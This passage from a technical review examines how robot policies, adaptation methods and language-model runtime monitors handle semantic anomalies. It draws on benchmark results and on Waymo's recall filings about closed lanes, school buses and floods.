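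The method might outperform RPL on ACDC-POC partly because it learned to spot generated objects, which appear in both the training and test images. On real photographs of road anomalies, its average precision was 74.6%, compared with 71.6% for RPL. On MUAD it reached only 36.1%, though RPL reached 27.7% and ordinary training 1.3%.

RobustNet and random colour changes are neither DRO nor domain adaptation, so their failure is only indirect evidence about those methods. But like image methods such as AdvST and CyCADA, they aim to keep the network's predictions the same however a scene looks. The remedy also covers only objects that belong to no familiar class. Traffic lights and trucks both have classes in Cityscapes, so this loss would train the network to be confident about a truck carrying traffic lights.

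### Unknown classes in the target domain

Most domain adaptation methods assume that the source and target contain the same classes. In open-set adaptation, the target may also contain classes that the source lacks, and aligning the features can then make objects from these new classes hard to distinguish from objects in the known classes.

Suppose a robot learns to sort cups, cans and bottles, and 20% of the unlabelled images from its new workplace show batteries. If domain-adversarial training succeeds completely, the source and target features have the same distribution, so any region of feature space that holds 1% of the source images also holds 1% of the target images. Batteries make up a fifth of the target images, so that region can hold at most 5% of the batteries. Any detector that uses these features and wrongly flags 1% of source images therefore catches at most 5% of the batteries.

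Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured the corresponding drop in performance when a model adapts during use. Their classifier knew the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Half the images in each batch showed these classes and half showed house numbers, all heavily degraded by noise, blur or similar effects. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC, the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random known one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

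| Method | Accuracy, known classes | AUROC, unknown against known |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| Tent with a separate probability for each class | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% |

Tent lowers the entropy of every prediction. This made the classifier more accurate on the photographs, but it also made the house numbers harder to distinguish from them. The other methods try to limit this side effect:

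- **SoTTA** learns only from images on which the model is already confident. This offers no protection when the model is confidently wrong.
- **OSTTA** ignores an image if an update lowers the model's confidence in its prediction for it.
- **UniEnt** compares each image with the typical features of the known classes. It lowers the entropy of predictions for images that seem familiar and raises it for the rest.
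- **Separate probabilities** replace the usual output, in which the class probabilities must add up to 1. The model can then give a house number a low probability for every class.

Even UniEnt rejected many images of known classes along with the unknown items. At the threshold with the best balance, it rejected 89.5% of the house numbers, but these mistaken rejections reduced its accuracy on known classes from 84.6% to 65.2%.

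The ranking also changed with the data, so an engineer could not tell from these results which method would reject the next unfamiliar object. In one of Li and Shelhamer's tests, the known classes appeared as drawings, sculptures and toys, and the unknown images showed other objects. SoTTA had the best AUROC, at 78.0%, and UniEnt fell to 39.2%, worse than guessing. In a test with heavily degraded photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, every adapted version of the standard network had an AUROC between 39% and 54%. One method reached about 70% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

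The damage also depends on how common the unknown items are. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), Tent's accuracy on known classes fell from 82.0% to 69.0% as the ratio of unknown to known images rose from 0.25 to 1.75, while the unadapted model stayed at about 81.7%. Adaptation does not always cause this drop, since an older method, CoTTA, stayed above 85% throughout. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object in one frame out of a thousand would suffer little of this damage to its weights, but it could still misclassify the object.

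*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses an uncertainty score and an image's closeness to the known classes to decide how the image may influence adaptation. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (2026) keeps the trained network frozen and corrects its predictions instead, so unknown images cannot alter its weights. It also notes that a method can correctly accept an image as belonging to a known class and still assign it to the wrong one.

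### Large robot policies under changes of meaning

A robot policy can fail on an unfamiliar object because it misidentifies the object or cannot grasp it. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 kinds of change on the same ten simulated tasks, using three vision-language-action models. It scored each trial from 0 to 1 by how far the robot got through the task, then ranked the changes by how much they moved the score in either direction.

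An unfamiliar object had the largest effect, followed by new object positions, extra clutter, instructions that required general knowledge, and instructions that referred to a person's needs. A moved camera ranked eighth, different lighting fourteenth, and blur and contrast last, so the changes that image translation handles best were among the least harmful. The comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning, though, because an unfamiliar object also looks different and needs a different grasp. Sedlacek and colleagues checked their simulator against nearly 800 physical trials, but those trials covered only visual and physical changes, so the results for reworded instructions come from simulation alone.

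A physical two-armed robot showed a similar order in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team. Soft toys placed as clutter reduced the performance of the team's strongest policy the least, a coloured cloth in the background reduced it more, and an unfamiliar object to handle reduced it the most. The team also used a video model to predict how the policy would behave. In many of the predicted failures, the policy went for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

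Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in *MESA*. Each simulated scene contains several objects that the robot could handle, so it has to use the instruction to choose. The researchers trained two widely used policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, on familiar tasks and varied one thing at a time. They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had no training on these tasks and moved the robot by calling software tools.

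| Success rate | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GR00T-N1.6, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 68.7% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| New positions or roles for the arms | 68.6% | 70.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 48.1% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 37.5% | 22.1% | 34.7% |
| New categories of object | 26.4% | 18.6% | 26.1% | 52.4% |

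Wilcox and colleagues also recorded how often a robot completed a different task from the one it was given. Of the tasks π0.5 completed with two arms, 92.9% were the assigned ones when the objects were familiar, but only 28.7% were when the objects came from new categories. Together with the success rates, these figures imply that it completed a wrong task in about 5% of trials with familiar objects and about 46% with new categories, where it still handled objects competently but often chose the wrong one.

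Changing the goal can be even more damaging. When *LangGap* (2026) altered the instructions for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks at which good policies nearly always succeed, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. When the new instruction named a different destination for the same object, the policy failed all 260 trials. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), its own policy typically fails under changed instructions by reverting to the task it had learned.

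In other tests, the type of change that lowered success rates most varied between policies. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 56.2% with visual changes and to 66.7% with changed wording. UniVLA also did better with changed wording than with visual changes, but the other five policies in the breakdown did two to eight points worse. On a related test, *Leap-VLA* had its lowest success rates under extreme lighting (53.5%) and with unfamiliar table textures (55.6%).

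One reason for the disagreement is that visual changes differ greatly. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general-purpose policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background.

A small drop in success after rewording can also be a bad sign, because the policy may be making little use of the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that rewording did less harm than most other changes, probably because the policies relied mainly on the scene. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), the performance of a policy called ACT hardly changed whatever the instruction was. When controlling two arms, π0.5 lost 64% of its original success rate with a paraphrased instruction and 72% with no instruction.

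Overall, new kinds of object and new goals seem to reduce performance more than changes in light or texture, though a moved camera or a cluttered table can reduce it as much as a reworded instruction. In nearly all these tests, the robot received instructions for the new object and the right response was to handle it, whereas a semantic anomaly usually comes with no new instruction.

The Gemini Robotics Team came closer to that case by using its video model to search for unsafe behaviour. The team edited hazards into pictures of a table and gave ambiguous requests, such as one for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. It found potentially unsafe behaviour and reproduced examples on the physical robot. These examples show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

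### Whether pre-training makes anomalies familiar

One objection is that few things are entirely unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. A policy may never have handled a syringe, but the network it was built from has probably processed many pictures of syringes and descriptions of their dangers. Pre-training would then supply examples that an ambiguity set around the robot's own data cannot.

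The results for GPT-6.1-Sol support this. It did no worse with new categories than with familiar tasks, succeeding in 52.4% of trials compared with 41.2%. The higher rate may be due to a different mix of tasks, since it succeeded in 64.1% of familiar pick-and-place trials but only 13.1% of familiar trials with hinged or sliding parts. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a similar result for GPT-6 Astra. Without training on robot data, it did best on simulated tasks that depended on meaning and worst on those that needed precise or fast movement.

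However, π0.5 also began as a network trained on web data, and its success rate still fell by more than half on new categories. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on robot data damages what the original network had learned. GR00T-N1.6 keeps its original network frozen, and with two arms it beat π0.5 on new categories despite being worse on familiar tasks. With one arm it did worse than π0.5 (14.1% against 26.4%), so freezing the network is not a complete solution. Wilcox and colleagues added similar robot demonstrations from 736 further tasks, but this did not significantly change the one-armed π0.5's success rate on new categories (23.0%).

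Newer policies do seem to retain more. *π0.7* (2026) reports that its policy followed instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. The policy also handled unusual requests better, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot easily tell how new a test instruction is, because their training data are so broad. The objection is hard to check for the same reason, since nobody can readily determine whether the training data covered a particular anomaly.

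In another test, π0.7 was told to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier policies tended to sort them the usual way, but π0.7 followed the instruction. Following unusual instructions is useful, but a semantic anomaly may require the robot to depart from its instructions even though they haven't changed.

### A language model as a runtime monitor

General knowledge can also help from outside the policy. Elhafsi and colleagues built a runtime monitor around a language model and tested it on a simulated car. Twice a second, the monitor performs three steps:

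1. An object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "traffic light on a truck".
2. A prompt asks the language model whether each object is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, and whether the car can drive safely near it.
3. The model classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

One of the prompt's worked examples describes a pedestrian with a bright green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light. The language model, text-davinci-003, is now several generations old.

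Elhafsi and colleagues ran tests with stop signs on billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. They report that the anomalies made the car stop in unsafe places, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway. They compared the monitor with SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty, and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of ordinary scenes.

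| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | All anomalies | False alarms on ordinary drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 32% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 5% |

The comparison favours the language model, because the thresholds for the other two methods allowed only 5% false alarms, while the language model raised false alarms in 46% of observations on ordinary drives with traffic lights. The scoring also rewards frequent alarms, since a single alarm while an anomaly is in view counts as a detection. On the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would detect 54% of anomalies that stayed in view for three seconds, or six observations.

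A further test gives stronger evidence that the model can reason about such scenes. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave it correct descriptions, it detected all 50 anomalies, and false alarms fell to 8% of observations across all the drives. Most of its earlier errors had therefore come from the object detector, which sometimes reported an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a billboard. But the model's reasoning was fragile. It once classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that cars should obey stop signs, and reordering the list of objects reversed that classification.

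The language model caught only 9% of the cases in which the object detector had made a mistake, while SCOD caught 80% at a similar rate of false alarms. The language model treats the list of detected objects as correct, whereas SCOD estimates how reliable the detections are. But SCOD has no information about what the objects mean together, so a robot could use both methods.

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials they added an unrelated object, such as a honey dipper, and in another 250 an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. Given descriptions from the simulator, the language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects. An autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs badly, flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the unrelated objects.

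These alarms did not predict whether the arm would fail. With a lookalike present, the arm failed in 113 of the 216 trials that the language model flagged (52%) and in 23 of the 34 unflagged trials (68%). The policy failed in about 30% of trials even without an added object, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and a monitor that checks for things that might confuse a robot cannot predict failures with other causes.

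### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can then do something safe. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that plans a safe fallback. Large models take several seconds to run, so FORTRESS queries them while the robot is working normally and stores the results.

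The system first prompts a vision-language model to find places that fit a general description, such as empty flat roofs where a drone could land. It also prompts a reasoning model to list broad failure modes for the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Many accidents fall under the same few failure modes, so the system does not need a description of every possible accident.

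A text embedding model then turns each failure mode φ, and each description ω of what is near the robot, into a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings have lists that point in similar directions. The distance between the two is

d(ω, φ) = 1 − cos(angle between their lists).

The engineers also have many descriptions of safe scenes from earlier operation. For each failure mode, FORTRESS sets a threshold Δ as large as possible while keeping at least a share 1 − α of these safe descriptions at a distance of Δ or more from the failure mode. A new description counts as unsafe if its distance is less than Δ.

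Ganai and colleagues give the example of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, exploring a room under construction. The robot can safely pass a person or a ladder, but it could injure a person on a ladder by coming too close. Suppose 95 of 100 safe descriptions are at least 0.60 away from "worker injury", and α is 5%. If "ladder" is 0.66 away and "person on a ladder" is 0.52 away, the robot may approach a ladder but not a person on a ladder, even if it has no earlier example of the two together.

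The calibration limits false alarms on scenes like those in the safe data, but it does not limit the share of hazards the system misses, because it uses no hazardous scenes. False alarms can also add up across failure modes. With ten modes and α at 5% for each, a system could flag up to half of all safe scenes, or about 40% if the errors were independent. The best versions in the published tests flagged 2% or 3%.

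Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe scenes classified as safe. The boat and vehicle tests used synthetic descriptions, and the ANYmal test used data from the physical robot. For comparison, they asked general models directly whether each scene was safe.

| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
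| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The best FORTRESS scores on the three tests were 0.97, 0.90 and 0.90, compared with 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87 for the best of the models that answered directly. But each FORTRESS score came from a different embedding model, and an engineer has to choose one before seeing the results. The lead is much smaller when scores are averaged over the three tests, with 0.86 for FORTRESS using Voyage AI and 0.84 for o3-mini answering directly.

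Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to missed hazards and false alarms. On the ANYmal data, FORTRESS detected 82% of hazards with Qwen2 and 59% with Voyage AI, whereas o3-mini detected 95% and o4-mini detected all of them. However, o3-mini wrongly flagged 20% of safe scenes and o4-mini flagged 30%, compared with 2% for FORTRESS with Qwen2. Where a missed hazard could injure someone and a false alarm would only cause a detour, o4-mini would have been the better choice on these data. The advantage of FORTRESS is speed, since its safety check took about 0.01 seconds on the drone's computer.

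When a runtime monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS looks for a path τ to one of the stored places by solving

min over τ of max over h of max over x in τ of θ_h(x).

Here x is a position on the path, and θ_h(x) is positive where hazard h makes that position unsafe. The hazards are the anticipated failure modes and collisions. Like DRO, this calculation takes the worst case, but over a list of hazards instead of a set of distributions. If every path to one roof is unsafe, the system tries another roof. In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than two earlier approaches, one of which could not avoid semantic hazards during the fallback. It also ran on a physical drone that had to find a safe roof, where planning took about 1.3 seconds.

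The system still depends on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and an object detector to describe the hazard in words. If the detector reported "person" and "ladder" separately, without reporting that the person was on the ladder, the robot might walk too close. Engineers also wrote the general fallback strategies by hand. For the car behind a truck carrying traffic lights, the danger is an unnecessary stop, so a fallback that pulled over on a motorway might itself cause an accident.

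### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares DRO, adaptation and monitoring on the same anomalies. Ganai and colleagues cite Re-Mix, ROAM and CyCADA as ways to make robots more robust, but they test FORTRESS only against other monitors and fallback planners. Elhafsi and colleagues discuss domain adaptation but don't test it. The main results in *Generalize or Detect?* compare training for new conditions with training to detect unknown objects, but include neither DRO nor adaptation. Li and Shelhamer compare adaptation methods on photographs, without testing DRO or using a robot.

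The 92% for Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor and the 26.4% for π0.5 are not directly comparable. The first is the share of anomalies that the monitor flagged at least once, and the second is the share of tasks that π0.5 completed with new kinds of object. A monitor could flag every anomaly and still leave the car stationary on a motorway. A fair test would give each method the same robot and the same anomalies, keep those anomalies from the developers until the methods were final, and count both harmful actions and needless stops.

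## What records of deployed robots show

Without a fair test of that kind, the next best evidence is how robots perform in daily use. Driverless cars have the fullest public record, partly because US companies must report safety defects they find in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers in cars without a human driver. Its recent filings describe several situations in which the difficulty was interpreting familiar things.

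### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back traffic behind it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

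Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

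Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 20 November it announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to apply to the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

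Cones and police cars must be common in the data of a company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. But a row of cones can close a lane that otherwise looks open, and a slow patrol car, which drivers could normally overtake, can mean that they must stay behind it. As with the truck carrying traffic lights, familiar objects called for an unusual response, but here the cars kept going when they should have held back.

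### Earlier entries into construction zones

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June because some had driven into closed construction zones. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 such cases. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

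Waymo attributed the May entries to its software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different remedies. If a car fails to recognise a closure because the cones look unusual in the dark, domain adaptation might help. If it recognises the closure but gives more weight to another hazard, better perception would not change the decision. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

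Waymo responded with a software update, which every driverless car had received by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more scope to help. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to the filing, though Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.

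The incidents appear to cluster, although Waymo described the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The new recall covers eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and the three on 9 November, which brings the total for the two recalls to 24. If the eight include the three cars near Burlingame, 18 of the 24 incidents happened on four days. One likely reason is that the cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next one probably will too, and the fleet can repeat a rare failure several times before anyone intervenes. Human drivers passing the same cones differ more from one another, and they can hear about a colleague's mistake on the radio news.

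### School buses, dark signals, hand signals and a flood

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. They slowed or stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the road.

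Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed an update that stops the software from prioritising clearing the road over waiting for the bus.

An update to one component had changed the predictions that another component received, so the engineers had in effect created a distribution shift inside the car, even though the buses had not changed. More images of school buses would probably not have prevented it. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* describes the problem as a failure to recognise school buses, but in Waymo's account the cars had responded to the buses before moving off.

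eWeek also mentions a blackout in San Francisco, during which Waymo had to take cars off the road because they could not drive properly without working traffic signals. This explanation may be oversimplified too. Still, a dark signal is a good example of a familiar object whose meaning has changed, because it no longer tells anyone when to go and drivers have to apply a different rule.

Waymo filed the second recall of November 2026 because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers directing traffic by hand signalled them to. Police sometimes need drivers to follow an officer's instructions instead of the posted rules, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo had already corrected the fault with a software update when it filed the recall.

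An incident on 20 April 2026 is the clearest case of a robot detecting a hazard correctly but responding wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A runtime monitor that only reported the water would not have helped, because the car lacked a suitable response. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restrictions may have been too narrow. About a month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

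### Software updates and restrictions

| Scene | What the cars did | Waymo's remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop arm out, autumn 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Software update | New order of priorities |
| Dark traffic signals in San Francisco | Could not drive properly | Took cars off the road | Restriction |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past the signs | Limits on freeway driving, then better awareness of closures | Restriction, then operating changes |
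| Flooded road, April 2026 | Slowed and drove on | Limits by weather and location | Restriction |
| Coned-off lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 | Drove between the cones | Freeway pause, then software update | Restriction, then better recognition and new priorities |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Entered them | No driverless freeway driving | Restriction |
| Officers' hand signals, recall of November 2026 | Did not stay stopped | Software update | Not disclosed |

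A "software update" can be a new rule, a retrained network or both. The school-bus fix sounds like a rule about priorities, and better recognition of construction zones probably involved some retraining, but Waymo's descriptions fit either approach.

Restrictions took effect faster than software updates. Waymo limited freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May, whereas the first corrected software reached cars four weeks later. The school-bus update reached the last cars eight weeks after the first known incident. A restriction also works even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. A car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if the cones are arranged in an unusual way, but it cannot make ordinary freeway trips either. The June update allowed those trips but did not stop the cars from entering closed lanes in the autumn.

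California also lets emergency officials temporarily restrict where autonomous vehicles can drive. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), these officials can tell a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that companies must respond to the officials' calls within 30 seconds. The cars don't have to detect the danger themselves, but a person has to notice it first, and two minutes may be too long if a car is already driving past a roadblock.

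### An 82% reduction in injury crashes

Waymo's safety figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo says that over that distance its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

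The 13 construction-zone entries of April and May fall within this period. None caused a crash, so they do not affect the 82% reduction. If each had injured someone, the total would have risen from 185 to 198 and the reduction would have been 81%. Closed lanes make up so little of all driving that a serious weakness there can hardly change the average. An injury count also gives a bruised passenger the same weight as a group of road workers struck at speed, and the DMV was concerned about the danger to workers.

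An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but its results are less favourable than Waymo's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Group DRO could target a gap between cities, but a city's average can hide poor performance around closed lanes, just as the national average does.

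The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. For example, Waymo says the school-bus failure appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, so it could not have shown up in miles driven on earlier software.

### What the records leave out

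Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars approach a closed freeway lane, so the rate at which they fail there is unknown. At half a million rides a week, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November come to about one for every 260,000 rides, but most rides never go near a closure. The failure rate would be about 1% if the cars approached 1,000 closed freeway lanes in those 40 days, and 22% if they approached 50. The June update could therefore have worked well except on a few unusual layouts, or it could have barely worked.

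Many near misses never reach the public record. Waymo found its first school-bus incident through its own monitoring. The incident involved no collision or citation, and it became public through the recall filing more than two months later. When NHTSA investigated, it had to ask Waymo for every other allegation of the same behaviour that the company knew of. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) summarises the state's annual report on autonomous vehicles with testing permits. The latest report covers more than 9 million test miles and includes a count of the times a safety driver took control. A car with nobody at the wheel has no safety driver, so its near misses cannot appear in that count.

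Records of successes are even harder to find. If a Waymo car correctly ignores a traffic light on the back of a truck, Waymo has no reason to report it. Recall filings therefore cannot show whether these cars handle most semantic anomalies or only a few. They also cover only vehicles, so they offer no direct evidence about household arms or delivery drones.

These incidents are not evidence for or against DRO or adaptation, because Waymo's filings do not disclose how it trained the models involved. Even if they did, judging either method would require knowing how often a similar car with ordinary training fails at the same closures.
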